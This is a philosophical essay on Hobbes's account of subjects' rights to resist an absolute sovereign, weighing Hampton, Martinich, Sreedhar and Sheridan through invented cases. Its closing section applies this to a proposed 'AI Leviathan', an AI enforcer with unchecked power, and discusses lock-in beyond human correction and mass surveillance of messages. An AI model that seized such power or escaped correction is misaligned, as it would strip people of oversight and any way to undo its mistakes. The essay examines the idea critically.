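Some readers think these chapters show Hobbes to be friendlier to religious freedom than his reputation suggests. Curley, in *Hobbes and the Cause of Religious Toleration*, raises the possibility that Hobbes supported toleration in both intention and action. Jolley argues that because Hobbes considers real worship inward, no sovereign can prevent it, so subjects have all the religious freedom they need for salvation.

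This freedom is secure but small. The king can't order Agnes to stop believing, but he can decide what the schools teach. Hobbes says that people in Christian countries believe the Bible because others have taught it to them from infancy. If the king closes the churches, Agnes may keep her faith until she dies, but her grandchildren may never hear of it.

*Leviathan* goes further in chapter 47, where Hobbes says that letting Christians choose their own ministers, as the independent congregations of the 1650s did, is "perhaps the best" arrangement. Jolley reads this as prudent advice to sovereigns, which is consistent with their right to impose one form of worship. Bejan, in *Difference without Disagreement*, emphasises Hobbes's conditions that people choose without contention and without judging doctrine by their affection for the minister. She thinks Hobbes could accept varied worship only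 if nobody argued about it in public. Under a king who allowed worship on these terms, Agnes could sing hymns with her friends but could not try to convert her neighbours. That would satisfy many believers, though not those who think God has told them to spread the faith.

### Something worse than death

A sovereign who governs by threatening death has little power over people who fear damnation more. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that anyone in his wits will give "absolute obedience" to the man whose sentence he believes will save or damn him. If Agnes believes this of her priest, the priest is her real sovereign and can rule her without soldiers.

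This explains why a book about government spends so long on what gets people into heaven. Hobbes also made hell less frightening. He told Bramhall that Scripture says the fire will destroy the wicked, body and soul, not that they will all suffer in it for ever. *Hell and Anxiety in Hobbes's Leviathan* suggests that he wanted people to worry less about whether they were going to hell and more about whether it existed and what it was like. In a 2006 conference paper, Travis Smith argues that Hobbes's version of toleration depends on playing down the afterlife, so that people care more about their physical safety.

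Even if Agnes expects hell to destroy her rather than torment her forever, she still has reason to refuse the king's order, because she would lose eternal life by bowing. To obey, she has to believe that she can bow and still be saved, and by Hobbes's own account nobody can make her believe that by command. Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes believed it himself. Springborg (2006) says in *Hobbes on religion* that opinion differs widely on how sincere and consistent his religious views were. But his argument is meant to persuade people like Agnes, and it can do that whatever he privately thought.

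If teaching fails, the king's best course is not to give the order. Hobbes asks what infidel king would be so unreasonable as to persecute a subject who expects Christ to return at the end of the world and thinks herself bound to obey the law until then. Agnes pays her taxes, and the king would gain nothing by killing her.

Hobbes had personal reasons to think about such orders. According to *Baiting the Bear*, he wrote his answer to Bramhall between 1667 and 1671, and by then his enemies in Parliament had accused *Leviathan* of heresy. He promised to say nothing on matters of faith that the Church of England forbade him to say, except "that Jesus Christ, the Son of God, died for my sins".

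## Do these rights make the sovereign an agent who can be dismissed?

When Jack fights the executioner and Ralph holds the castle, the king remains in office, and Peter still owes him taxes. The American philosopher Jean Hampton thought that Hobbes could not keep resistance within these limits. In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), she argued that subjects who keep the right to defend themselves also keep the right to decide whether to go on having a king, which would make him more like their employee than their master.

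Some of Hobbes's contemporaries had similar suspicions. Hampton opens the chapter *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument* with Richard Cumberland's complaint that Hobbes offers kings gifts with one hand and with the other "treacherously plunges a dagger into their very hearts".

### Hampton's argument

The legal philosopher Jody Kraus summarises her case in *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993). With the middle steps filled in, it runs:

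1. An absolute sovereign is free to rule as he sees fit, so his subjects must alienate all their rights to him.
2. Hobbes's psychology and ethics together leave everyone a right of self-defence that they cannot alienate.
3. Whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means, and to judge which means are necessary.
4. Obeying the ruler is one means of staying alive, and getting rid of him may be another. So subjects keep the right to judge whether to go on obeying.
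5. A ruler whose subjects keep that right is their agent, not their master.

Hampton calls the position in the first step "alienation theory" and compares it to slavery. The comparison fits the extent of the sovereign's power better than its source. Hobbes thinks a captive in chains owes his master nothing, whereas subjects have made a covenant.

She attacks only the validity of Hobbes's argument, meaning whether its conclusion follows from its premises. She is willing to suppose that people are as he describes them, but argues that such people could not set up an absolute ruler. In her view, this problem "renders the entire Hobbesian justification for absolute sovereignty invalid".

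Martinich agrees that Hobbes's principles entail a right to rebel, but he thinks "invalid" is the wrong word for the argument for absolute sovereignty. He believes that the principles contradict one another, and anything follows from a contradiction. On his view, the argument is valid but not cogent, because the same principles entail both that the sovereign is absolute and that he is not. Martinich says that anyone who wants to save absolute sovereignty has to tighten at least one of the principles, and he suggests the one in step 3.

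Step 1 is also open to doubt. Hobbes says plainly in chapter 14 that people cannot alienate some rights, so he never thought the sovereign needed them all. Curran (2019), in *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects*, points out that subjects give up "my right of governing myself", a single right, though Hobbes often uses the plural "rights" elsewhere. She takes this to be the right to be one's own sovereign, not the right to run one's own life. Pomona College's notes describe what subjects give up as the liberty to ignore the sovereign's orders.

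Hampton can reply that Hobbes needs subjects to give up more than he admits. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he denies that the sovereign is subject to the civil laws, because there would then have to be a judge above him with power to punish him. That judge would be the real sovereign and would need another judge above him, and so on without end. But if subjects may judge whether the king deserves their obedience, they seem to sit above him in the same way.

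Hobbes says in *De Cive* that a multitude is many people who each have their own will and judgment, so the subjects are not a judge in the sense he fears. If Peter decides that he is no longer safe, his decision doesn't bind Hugh. There is therefore no court above the king, but Hampton doesn't need one, because Hobbes also fails to get what he wanted if nobody has the last word on whether to obey.

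### The ruler as an agent

According to Kraus, Hampton drops alienation theory and falls back on an "agency theory", which she reconstructs from neglected parts of Hobbes's writings. This theory justifies a ruler who has only limited power and authority and acts as the subjects' agent. Kraus thinks Hampton's main aim was to defend it on Hobbes's behalf, keeping his insights but discarding his most notorious conclusion.

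Suppose Peter falls ill and hires a steward to sell his cloth. The steward can make contracts that bind Peter, but Peter has only lent him this authority. Peter can take it back if the steward cheats him, or if Peter recovers and no longer needs help. According to agency theory, subjects lend a ruler the authority to settle disputes and punish crimes because this makes them safer, and they can withdraw that authority when it no longer does.

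Much of this sounds like Hobbes's comparison of the sovereign to an attorney. But in his covenant each subject authorizes the sovereign and also gives up the right of self-government, and agency theory includes only the authorization. Someone who had only authorized a representative might dismiss him at will, as Peter can dismiss the steward.

Separating authorization from the transfer of rights also weakens one of Hampton's reasons for dropping the surrender of rights. She thinks people cannot authorize an absolute sovereign while reserving a right to resist him. If Petrakis is correct that authorizing an act does not require transferring a right, they can do both.

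Hampton uses game theory to explain how people would appoint a ruler, as Zenzinger describes in *Critical Notice*, a review of her book. If Ruth and Tom have no government, each would most like to rule, would next prefer to be ruled by the other, and would least like to have no single ruler. They both want to agree on a ruler but differ about whom to choose. Hampton suggests that a group could settle this by bargaining or by repeated ballots, in which people first vote for themselves and then switch to whoever is most likely to win.

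Now suppose they have chosen a third person, and each must decide whether to submit. For Ruth the outcomes rank as follows:

| | Tom submits | Tom holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth submits | 1 | 2 |
| Ruth holds out | 4 | 3 |

Tom's rankings mirror Ruth's. Holding out alone is worst because the holdout must face the ruler and the other subject together. Each does better to submit, whatever the other does.

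These rankings also suggest why a king is harder to dismiss than a steward. Peter can dismiss his steward alone, but if Ruth stops obeying while Tom still obeys, she gets her worst outcome. Even if Tom stops too, she would rather submit. Nobody will begin to dismiss the king unless he becomes so weak or so dangerous that the rankings change.

Zenzinger finds the agency reading interesting but thinks it leaves Hampton with a difficulty about short-sighted people. Hampton explains conflict without a government partly by supposing that some people cannot see or don't care about the long-term benefits of cooperation. Zenzinger argues that these people could not bargain over future favours or change their votes sensibly. The prudent would have to choose a ruler and force the short-sighted to submit, so the ruler would be a conqueror to them.

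Hampton can't avoid this problem by assuming that everyone is prudent, because then there would be no conflict for a ruler to end. In Zenzinger's example, prudent people recognise one another more than six times in ten, so they refuse to cooperate only when the short-sighted outnumber them. In that case, they may be too few to control the rest.

Kraus raised wider doubts about the theories of Hampton, Kavka and Gauthier in his dissertation, *Contemporary Hobbesian Contractarianism* (1987). He found that such theories tend to run into collective action problems, where what is rational for each person is not rational for the group. Removing a bad ruler is an example, since everyone may gain when he goes, but each person would rather let others take the risk.

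He also argued that these theories assume so little about morality that they struggle to reach strong moral conclusions. This is a serious problem for the claim that subjects may dismiss their ruler. Curran quotes Hampton as saying that chapter 21 explains when it is "right (i.e., prudent)" for subjects to renege on their contract. If that is all "right" means, the right to dismiss a ruler means only that disobeying him would be wise. Peter's right to dismiss his steward involves more than this, because the steward has a duty to hand back the keys.

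### A right to the means

Hobbes does hold the principle in step 3. In chapter 18 he writes that "whosoever has right to the end, has right to the means", and infers that the sovereign may judge what peace and defence require. In *De Cive* he uses the same principle to show that people without a government may do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. Hampton needs the principle to apply to subjects who already have a government.

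Martinich objects that the principle is too strong. Every right that people lay down was part of the right of nature, and so was a means of staying alive. If keeping the right to preserve themselves meant keeping the right to every means of doing so, people could not lay down any right. Tom could refuse to repay Ruth's grain whenever he judged that he would be safer with a full barn. There could be no absolute ruler, but subjects could not owe obedience to an agent either, even before they dismissed him.

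Hampton might accept this, since on her reading subjects never had more than a prudential reason to obey. But Hobbes says of the cases in chapter 21 that subjects may refuse "without injustice", because they never gave up the right to refuse. He doesn't present their refusal as a prudent breach of contract.

A weaker principle would cover only the means a person has not given away. Suppose a woman sells the field in front of her cottage, keeping only the footpath. She still has a right to reach her door, but not by driving a cart across the new owner's wheat. In the same way, Jack may use his fists against the executioner, because he never gave up the right to defend his own body. But he can't call on his brother for help, because his brother gave up the right to defend other people against the sovereign. Martinich reasons similarly when he says subjects have given up the other rights they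 would need to organise a rebellion.

Under the weaker principle, the starving man may still take bread if Hobbes is right that no law could have obliged him to go without it. But the principle does not give subjects a general right to judge whether their ruler is still worth keeping. To derive this general right from the right of self-defence, Hampton would have to show that subjects kept it when they gave up governing themselves.

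### An unlimited sovereign with limited claims to obedience

Sreedhar takes Hampton's problem seriously but thinks Hobbes can keep both absolute rule and the right to resist. Curran quotes her view that "Hobbes does not think that absolute sovereignty requires absolute obedience". In Sreedhar's account, the sovereign may command anything with impunity, but subjects are not obliged to obey every command. A condemned man and a son ordered to kill his father may disobey because the government can do without their obedience.

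She supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose plague breaks out, and the king orders everyone aboard Peter's ship to stay there for forty days. Peter feels well and thinks the order is foolish. If the order were only advice, he would weigh it against the money he is losing. But for Raz, an order from someone with authority gives Peter both a reason to stay aboard and a reason not to act on his own view of the matter. Raz calls the latter an exclusionary reason. It is "second-order" because it concerns which other reasons Peter should act on.

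An exclusionary reason can exclude some considerations but not others. The king's order may exclude Peter's opinions about trade and plague without excluding the fact that the ship is sinking. So subjects could owe obedience even when they disagree with an order, while still acting on their own judgment when their lives are in danger.

Another dissertation, *Hobbesian Political Authority and the Right of Resistance* (1994), had already used Raz in this way. It argues that Hobbesian authority can be limited in scope and still be absolute. It also accepts that subjects who keep some private judgment can to some extent assess whether the ruler's orders are legitimate, which is close to what worried Hampton.

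Martinich replies that Hobbes has no concept of an exclusionary reason. In his view, when Hobbes calls the doctrine that every private man is judge of good and evil poisonous, he means only that subjects have given up the right to judge. Martinich also complains that Sreedhar redescribes parts of Hobbes in Raz's terms and then uses Raz's theory as though it were Hobbes's own.

Hobbes comes close to the idea in chapter 25, *Of Counsel*. He says that someone who gives a command expects to be obeyed simply because he wills it, whereas someone who gives advice argues from the benefit to the person he is advising. But Martinich is right to warn against borrowing the rest of Raz's theory. Raz thinks that people normally have authority over others only if those others would do better by their own reasons if they followed orders than if they decided for themselves. If Peter may ask whether the king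 still passes that test, he is judging the king much as Hampton said he would.

Martinich also mocks the result by imagining subjects who assure King James that he may command as he wishes and they may do as they wish. He thinks people seem to have little or no obligation to obey if they can't transfer the right of self-defence. But that follows only if the right of self-defence includes a right to every useful means, and Martinich has just told Hampton that this principle is too strong. On the weaker principle, Peter must pay his taxes and stay aboard his ship until it sinks.

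Curran objects to Sreedhar from the other side, because she thinks any right to resist undermines absolutism. She compares Hobbes with the sixteenth-century French writer Jean Bodin, who said that subjects may not attack the life or honour of an absolute monarch, whatever he has done. But Jack does not attack the king when he fights the executioner. Hobbes's sovereign is absolute if the word means that no subject may overrule or punish the ruler, as it does in Bodin's passage. He falls short only if absolute rule requires everybody to obey every order, and Hobbes never said that subjects must do so.

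### Resisting a ruler and dismissing him

Hohfeld distinguished the liberties and claims that help to explain Jack's hanging from powers, which are abilities to change people's rights and duties. He classed the ability to dismiss somebody as a power. When Peter dismisses his steward, the steward loses the right to sell Peter's cloth.

Nothing Jack can do on the scaffold dismisses the king. If Jack escapes, the king may still hang him, the guards must still try to catch him, and his brother is still forbidden to help him. If Jack renounces the king altogether, he becomes an enemy instead of a criminal, but the king keeps his authority over everyone else.

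People can also have the power to dismiss their rulers without the liberty to resist them. Voters in a modern democracy can vote out their government, but they have no right to fight the police who come to arrest them. So Hampton needs a further argument to show that subjects who may resist the sovereign may also dismiss him.

Hobbes explicitly denies that subjects can dismiss a sovereign. Sheridan quotes chapter 18, where he says they may not make a new covenant to obey someone else without the sovereign's permission. In *De Cive* he considers the objection that subjects who created the sovereign's authority by agreement could also end it by agreement. He answers that they will never be unanimous, and that each is obligated to the ruler as well as to the others, because each has given the ruler a right. So even all of them together cannot take away his authority without his consent.

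Subjects can still lose their duty to obey without dismissing anyone. If a fire destroys all Peter's cloth, the steward has nothing left to sell, but Peter has not dismissed him. Hobbes's rule that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them works the same way. When a king loses his army and his country to an invader, his subjects no longer owe him obedience, though they have made no decision against him.

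Curran takes this rule further, arguing that sovereignty dissolves when the sovereign fails to provide for the safety of the people, which includes a reasonably comfortable life. But Hobbes's condition in chapter 21 is only that the sovereign is "able to protect them". A king who can protect his subjects but ruins their trade has failed in his duty to God without losing his right to their obedience.

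Hampton could say that subjects don't need a formal power of dismissal. If enough people stop obeying, the king will lose his taxes and soldiers, and their separate refusals will have removed him. However, most of those people would need a right to refuse. Peter is safe in his shop, so self-defence gives him no reason to withhold his taxes. If the king were trying to kill all his subjects, his protection would already have failed, and he would have no office left to be dismissed from. A rightful dismissal has to include people who are safe today but think they would be safer under another ruler.

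Hobbes's denials leave open whether people could have made a different covenant that let them dismiss the sovereign. Pomona College's *Hobbes on sovereignty* argues that Hobbes has to find a contradiction in setting up a state while keeping the option to dissolve it. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he says that a king whose power others have limited is a minister of those who had the right to limit him, and not a sovereign. By that standard, Hampton's agent is a minister, so Hampton has to say who the sovereign is.

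Modern governments give Hobbes some support here. According to Pomona's other notes, the political scientist Juan Linz found in 1990 that, apart from the United States, only Chile had managed a century and a half of fairly undisturbed presidential government, and its democracy collapsed in the 1970s. Linz blamed this poor record partly on the fact that presidents and legislatures both claimed to speak for the people, with no democratic principle to settle their disputes. Parliamentary systems have fewer such disputes because the leader of the majority runs the government.

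But a parliament can also dismiss that leader without a war. So it seems a state can have a ruler who is easy to dismiss, provided some recognised body decides when he goes. Hobbes would call that body the sovereign. His objection is stronger against a theory in which each subject decides separately, like the one Hampton derives from the right of self-defence.

### Who judges the danger and how near it must be

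Suppose the king starts hanging merchants who lent money to his ambitious cousin. He has hanged four so far. Peter once lent the cousin twenty pounds, but nobody has accused Peter of anything. May Peter join a plot to put the cousin on the throne?

Martinich, who limits the right of self-preservation to immediate threats, would deny that it makes the sovereign an agent whom subjects can dismiss. He notes that the passage in chapter 27 of *Leviathan* about breaking the law to save one's life concerns the terror of "present death".

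He also notices that Hampton could reply. If people may resist wounds and prison because these could lead to death later, a man who fights arrest is resisting a distant danger, and Peter could claim to be doing the same. But the man who fights arrest has officers at his door, even if any execution is months away. His right covers harms other than death, but it doesn't follow that it covers harms nobody has begun to inflict.

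Readers also disagree about whether Peter may judge the danger for himself. Sheridan quotes Howard Warrender's view that each subject must decide when his overall obligation to the sovereign ends. Alan Ryan similarly thought that subjects would have to spend much of their time watching how the government performs. Sheridan answers that subjects may judge threats to themselves but not the peace and security of the state. She points out that Hobbes includes private judgment of good and evil, but not resistance in self-defence, among the diseases of a commonwealth.

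Curran cites a line from chapter 21 where Hobbes says that people give their obedience to protection "wheresoever a man seeth it". This suggests that subjects judge for themselves whether anyone is protecting them. That is consistent with Sheridan's division, since whether Peter has any protection is a question about Peter. The plot is harder to classify because Peter fears for his own life, but has to judge how the king is governing to decide whether he is in danger.

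Hobbes's proof that nobody can give up the right to resist a killer can be used to test how far that right extends. A man gains nothing by promising not to resist someone who is trying to kill him, but he does gain by giving up the right to act against distant dangers if others give it up too. Peter, for example, is much safer if his neighbours have no right to kill him over what he might do next year. So the same argument explains why Jack keeps his right to fight the executioner and why Peter could have given up his right to plot.

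The king differs from the neighbours because he has given up none of his rights. Hobbes could answer that if subjects may strike first at the king, he has a reason to strike first at them, so most subjects will live longer under a king who does not fear them. But this answer depends on how kings usually behave, and Peter may now have good evidence that his king is an exception.

It then matters whether a covenant still binds someone who would do better to break it. If Hobbes's answer to the Foole is only a rule of thumb, as Green thinks, Peter may plot when he has strong enough evidence that the plot is his best chance. Hampton would then be nearly right, since the king would keep his subjects only as long as they found him worth obeying. But if Finkelstein is right that Hobbes expects people to stick to plans that were rational to make, Peter must wait until the king turns on him.

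A passage that let subjects in no present danger leave a king who could still protect them would show that Hobbes thought sovereigns could be dismissed, but Chapter 18 points firmly the other way. Whether his premises allow him to deny this is a separate question. To prove that they don't, Hampton would have to show that people with the psychology Hobbes describes could never keep a promise about distant dangers once keeping it seemed to do them more harm than good.

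Punishment makes that hard to show. The threat of hanging cannot stop Jack from resisting on the scaffold, but it can deter Peter from joining the plot, because he will probably live if he stays at home. Peter therefore has a reason to keep his promise even if he cares only about his own safety, and other people have a reason to rely on it. But the threat weakens as the hangings continue. If the king executes so many lenders that Peter expects to die whether he plots or not, Peter has as little to lose as Jack.

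## The case that narrow rights strengthen absolute rule

Hampton thought the right of self-defence made Hobbes's sovereign an agent whom subjects could dismiss. The usual answer is that the right is too narrow to weaken him. A bolder answer is that the right strengthens him, because an absolute ruler is safer when subjects openly keep this one right than when they have supposedly given up everything.

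### What the sovereign loses by conceding the right

Suppose a sovereign could choose between two forms of submission. In the first, each subject promises to pay taxes, to help enforce the law against others, and not to resist if a court sentences him to hang. The second leaves out the last promise. A sovereign who chooses the second still gets taxes and help enforcing the law, and he needs guards at executions under either form.

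The short form is also harder to attack, because the long form contains a term that Hobbes thinks no sensible person could mean. Someone who wanted to avoid his taxes might use that term to argue that the whole agreement was a mistake. Without it, the covenant is one a rational person could make, and he no longer has that excuse for breaking it.

Hobbes's views on slavery show how much more a ruler gains from a covenant with an exception for self-defence than from no covenant at all. Luban (2018), in *Hobbesian Slavery*, points out that Hobbes gives an unlimited right to resist by force only to slaves, by which he means captives in chains who have made no covenant. Jack, the condemned deserter, may fight only for his own life, and nobody else may help him.

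States don't rely much on convicted people's sense of duty. Ristroph treats the guns and clubs of the American legal system as incentives for people facing punishment to behave more like Socrates than like the outlaw Clyde Barrow. A sovereign who already has such weapons loses little by admitting that people like Barrow never promised to submit to punishment.

### A right that no people, parliament or church can use

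Deborah Baumgold's *Hobbes's Political Theory* (1988) helps to explain why an absolutist could give this right to individuals. Gutnick Allen cites her observation that "private rights" in this period normally meant rights that belonged to the people as a body and to its representatives. A parliament could use such a right against a king. Hobbes gives the right to resist to each person separately, and Baumgold is among the scholars who find in his theory no "people" in whose name anyone could challenge the sovereign. On this reading, Hobbes's individualism supports his absolutism, since Parliament cannot invoke a right that belongs only to individuals.

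Sheridan cites a similar view from the historian Quentin Skinner, who thinks Hobbes aimed his theory of the covenant at two opponents. Hobbes traced the king's authority to the people in order to answer those who said that kings ruled by divine right. He also argued, against Parliament, that people who authorize a ruler must accept his actions as their own, so the covenant puts no limits on him.

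A church also has no right of its own to resist, although each of its members has a right to stay alive. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers people who excuse their disobedience by claiming a new covenant with God. He answers that people can make a covenant with God only through someone who represents God's person, and that only the sovereign does so. He calls the claim "so evident a lie, even in the pretender's own consciences".

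People can still cooperate without being a single body. Hobbes says in the *Elements of Law* that fear of an invader or hope of plunder can bring men together, but that they fall out once the action is over, because their judgments differ and they compete for honour.

Even temporary cooperation can be dangerous. Schrock calls the problem of collective resistance in Hobbes the "Medellin Cartel crisis", after the Colombian drug traffickers. A cartel has money, weapons and discipline, and if all its members face death, each can say that he is only defending himself. Under Hobbes's argument, such a group cannot claim to speak for the country, as Parliament did to its great advantage in the 1640s, but it can still use its weapons.

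### What a condemned prisoner may judge

Sheridan argues that the right of self-preservation could give subjects a lawful way to oppose the state only if it amounted to more than one frightened person's resistance. She thinks it doesn't, and concludes that the right has "no political teeth at all".

She begins by arguing that the right puts no duty on the sovereign and doesn't depend on any fault in the subject's sentence. In *Rights of the Individual*, a reprint of part of chapter 21, Hobbes says that a man may disobey an order to kill himself "though justly condemned".

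Sheridan then separates this resistance from the kind Hobbes feared. In chapter 29, Hobbes calls the law "the public conscience", which subjects have already agreed to follow. He argues that if they obeyed only the laws they privately approved of, they would obey the sovereign only as far as each saw fit. In chapter 21, he compares the civil laws to artificial chains that run from the sovereign's lips to the subjects' ears. Sheridan relies on these passages to argue that subjects may judge threats to themselves but not the security of the state.

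She even says that justified resistance seems to require subjects to accept the state's authority. On her reading, a soldier who runs from battle out of fear does no injustice, but one who runs because he disagrees with the war does.

This is more than her case needs, and Hobbes's text doesn't clearly support it. He contrasts fear with treachery, and doesn't discuss a soldier who is both frightened and opposed to the war. Jack's struggle on the scaffold doesn't become unjust because he shouts that the law against desertion is wicked. Hobbes even extends the liberty to rebels who took up arms unjustly, and they are unlikely to have thought well of the sovereign. Sheridan also limits self-defence by the rule that subjects may not refuse when refusing would frustrate the purpose of government, but Hobbes applies that rule to dangerous and dishonourable tasks. It would be simpler to say that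 Jack's opinions don't matter because his right covers only the defence of his own body. He may despise the law as long as he doesn't recruit others to overthrow it.

Sheridan has another reason to think that resistance is not a political act. People may choose not to use a right, but Hobbes says that they try to preserve themselves by a necessity of nature. The historian Richard Tuck therefore thought this right looked more like a duty. He suggested that Hobbes kept calling it a right partly because he had already done so in public, and a change would have drawn attention to a controversial view. Sheridan compares Hobbes with Descartes, who thought that the passions make us want what is naturally useful to us. A condemned man who struggles because he is terrified isn't withdrawing his consent to be governed.

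This account fits a person facing execution better than one in prison. A prisoner who spends two years digging a tunnel is following a plan, which terror alone doesn't explain. Sheridan herself says that self-preservation results from each person's own judgment of the threats to their safety, and Hobbes's critics worry about that judgment.

### How near the danger must be

One way to limit this judgment is to let subjects act only against imminent dangers, as Martinich proposes. He points out that even Sreedhar, who defends a right to rebel, at one point describes the right of self-defence as a right to avoid "an immediate threat of death".

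The limit can't mean only dangers within the hour, since Ralph's men may prepare for soldiers still a week away. Gutnick Allen also thinks a prisoner may presumably resist at any point in a long sentence, even though nothing threatens his life.

In both cases, somebody is already harming these particular people or has decided to. That seems a better test than how soon the harm will come. A woman whose execution is a month away passes it, while a man who thinks the king is becoming cruel does not. This test still rules out most rebellions, because people usually rebel before anyone has condemned them by name.

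### Counting 1,000 subjects

Suppose a sovereign has 1,000 subjects, and a court has sentenced three of them to death for a robbery they committed together. Each may fight the executioner, and since they face death for the same crime, they may help one another. The other 997 may not help them, and must help catch them if they escape and the sovereign asks.

Now suppose that 400 of the 997 come to fear for their lives. If they have only watched the hangings and decided that the sovereign is cruel, then by the test just described they have no right to resist yet. But if he has ordered his soldiers to kill everyone in the valley where the 400 live, because he wrongly thinks they hid the robbers' money, each of them may resist, and they may defend one another.

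| | May resist | Outsiders who may help them | Must help the sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three face execution | 3 | 0 | 997 |
| 400 more think he is cruel | 3 | 0 | 997 |
| He orders the deaths of the 400 | 403 | 0 | 597 |

The first two rows support Sheridan. The sovereign has conceded a right to everybody, but only three people can use it, and he can set the other 997 against them. General fear does not change this as long as it stays general. Even in the last row, the 400 may not march on the capital to install a better king, and if the sovereign calls off the soldiers and the 400 have good reason to believe him, they must obey him again.

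The figure of 597 is less certain than it looks. An order to attack 400 desperate people is dangerous, so under chapter 21 the others may refuse it unless their refusal would defeat the purpose of government, and the sovereign will say that it would. A farmer outside the valley may think that killing his innocent neighbours won't help keep the peace, but on Sheridan's reading that is a judgment about public safety, which he isn't entitled to act on. He is therefore obliged to help because the sovereign says his help is needed, even though the sovereign has just made a terrible mistake.

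### Whether private judgment of danger spreads

The farmer may also wonder whether his own valley will be next. Sheridan allows him to judge this because it concerns his own life, but most of his evidence is how the sovereign has treated other people. Howard Warrender, Alan Ryan and Peter Steinberger all thought, for different reasons, that private judgment could not stay within narrow limits.

Warrender argued that the sovereign cannot create the duty to obey him by commanding it, because his commands bind nobody unless that duty already exists. Warrender traced this duty to natural law, which each person interprets for himself, and inferred that each subject decides when the duty ends. The sovereign therefore depends on his subjects' reluctance to break natural law and must keep them believing that they ought to obey. Warrender called this the sovereign's "appalling weakness".

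Sheridan replies that Hobbes describes people without a government as trying to survive, not to carry out God's commands. She cites the political philosopher Brian Barry, who argued that obligations in *Leviathan* come only from contracts. This is a good objection to Warrender's account of natural law, but it doesn't resolve his worry, because someone who obeys in order to survive also has to decide whether obedience is keeping him alive.

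Ryan said that Hobbes leaves individuals the "right to decide whether obedience is worth it". He thought the theory had to leave room for a full revolution in extreme cases. Steinberger said that the bonds of the commonwealth dissolve when it fails to achieve what people created it for. He thought the right of self-defence was broad enough to support a theory of legitimate revolution "or at least its functional equivalent".

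Whether fear would spread through the 1,000 depends on how many people each use of force frightens into resisting. Suppose each person the sovereign attacks leads two others to expect the same and resist, and he then attacks them too. Three resisters become 9, then 21, 45, 93, 189, 381 and 765. If it takes two attacks to frighten one more person into resisting, the total never rises above six. The critics are therefore right if each attack creates more than one new resister on average, while Sheridan is right if the average is well below one.

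The sovereign has considerable control over that average. When he hangs three robbers after a public trial, onlookers learn that they can stay safe by not robbing anyone. But when he sends soldiers into a valley on a false suspicion, people in the next valley learn only that innocence didn't protect their neighbours. Even then, many frightened people will stay at home. Gutnick Allen cites scholars, including Baumgold, who doubt that a rebellion against Hobbes's sovereign could succeed, and also cites Kraus's view that the sovereign's strength and the danger of life without a government would probably deter even large groups.

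It is also doubtful that the reserved right causes the fear to spread. People in the valley would fight for their lives even if they had promised not to, and their neighbours would be just as alarmed. A sovereign who refused to concede the right would face the same 400 resisters and would also have a grievance against them for breaking a promise. The right does, however, give people a respectable excuse. If 400 people simply hate a tax, they can all say that they fear for their lives, and because each judges his own danger, it is hard to prove that they are lying. The test of a definite threat helps here because other people can check whether there was an order to kill the 400.

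The sovereign can still hang people who make the excuse dishonestly without doing them an injustice. This suggests the right leaves his authority intact even when his power is collapsing. Gutnick Allen quotes Terry Heinrichs, who argues that a ruler may avoid impoverishing his subjects because they might rebel, but that this doesn't give them a right to rebel. Hobbes regards rebellion as the natural punishment for negligent rule, much as illness is for drinking too much.

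But Gutnick Allen comes close to Steinberger's position, because she thinks people who rebel against a failing state fight as enemies, not as subjects. She adds that once they judge that the state is persistently failing to protect them, the sovereign's belief that they are still his subjects is "irrelevant". If so, the 400 in the second row of the table could give themselves the liberty to fight just by concluding that a cruel sovereign no longer protects them, which for Steinberger's purposes is equivalent to a right to rebel.

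The case for narrow rights therefore requires the duty to obey to depend on the sovereign's power to protect his subjects, not on their confidence in him. The 400 would then owe obedience even to a cruel sovereign, as long as he can keep the peace and has not turned on them. Mansell (2024), in *Hobbesian resistance and the law of nature*, doubts that any such division can save the theory. He argues that Hobbes puts the sovereign's judgment above the individual's while keeping principles from the natural law tradition, and that this combination makes resistance irreconcilable with sovereignty. Resistance and sovereignty seem compatible in the case of the three robbers, since the sovereign decides who is to hang and each robber decides only whether to struggle. The conflict is more serious for the farmer in the next valley, who has to decide whether the soldiers are coming for him too. If he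 waits until he is sure, it may be too late to bar the road.

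## Rights of resistance against an overwhelmingly powerful AI ruler

A farmer resisting the sovereign could block the road because the soldiers had to march up it, and he could hope that some of them did not want to kill their neighbours. Neither fact would help him against flying machines that always follow orders. A ruler with such machines would come much closer than any king to the power that Hobbes thought only God had. Some writers on AI have considered creating such a ruler to keep humanity safe.

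### A single enforcer

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis compared three ways to make existential risk from AI (human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) negligible. Governments could agree to stop developing AI beyond a set level. Developers could prioritise defensive technologies, so that defence stays ahead of attack. Or people could empower a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with advanced AI, to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The group called this enforcer an AI Leviathan.

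The first developer of sufficiently advanced AI might impose it on everyone else as a ruler, much as Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to make other countries disarm. Or several developers might set it up together to avoid a dangerous rivalry. In Hobbes's terms, the first case resembles conquest and the second agreement, and he thought both could create a valid government.

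An AI Leviathan could end up with as much power as Hobbes's sovereign, even if its only job is to stop every dangerous project, if nobody else may judge what that job requires. Hobbes held that whoever has a right to the end has a right to the means, and he let the sovereign judge what peace requires. An AI with the same right might judge that it has to read everyone's messages and inspect every computer.

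Convergence did not choose among the three approaches. It admitted that an AI Leviathan carries a risk of lock-in, because people might be unable to correct mistakes they made in building it once it had power. It also left open who should build it, when it should receive its power and how it would represent humanity's collective interests.

Convergence suggested that an AI Leviathan is not worth having if the first one is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This test seems too strict. If the chance of bad goals is 30% and a moratorium has a 20% chance of success, the AI Leviathan fails the test despite having a 70% chance of pursuing acceptable goals. It would make more sense to compare the 70% with the 20%, and then to allow for lock-in, because people can lift a moratorium they regret but may be unable to remove an AI Leviathan.

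Lock-in would also remove one way for Hobbes's subjects to be released from their duty to obey. They owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and kings lose that ability when invaders defeat their armies. Hobbes called the state a "mortal god", but an AI Leviathan that no rival could ever defeat would always be able to protect people. Anyone who had covenanted to obey it might therefore never be released from that duty, however badly it governed, though they would still have their reserved rights if it turned on them.

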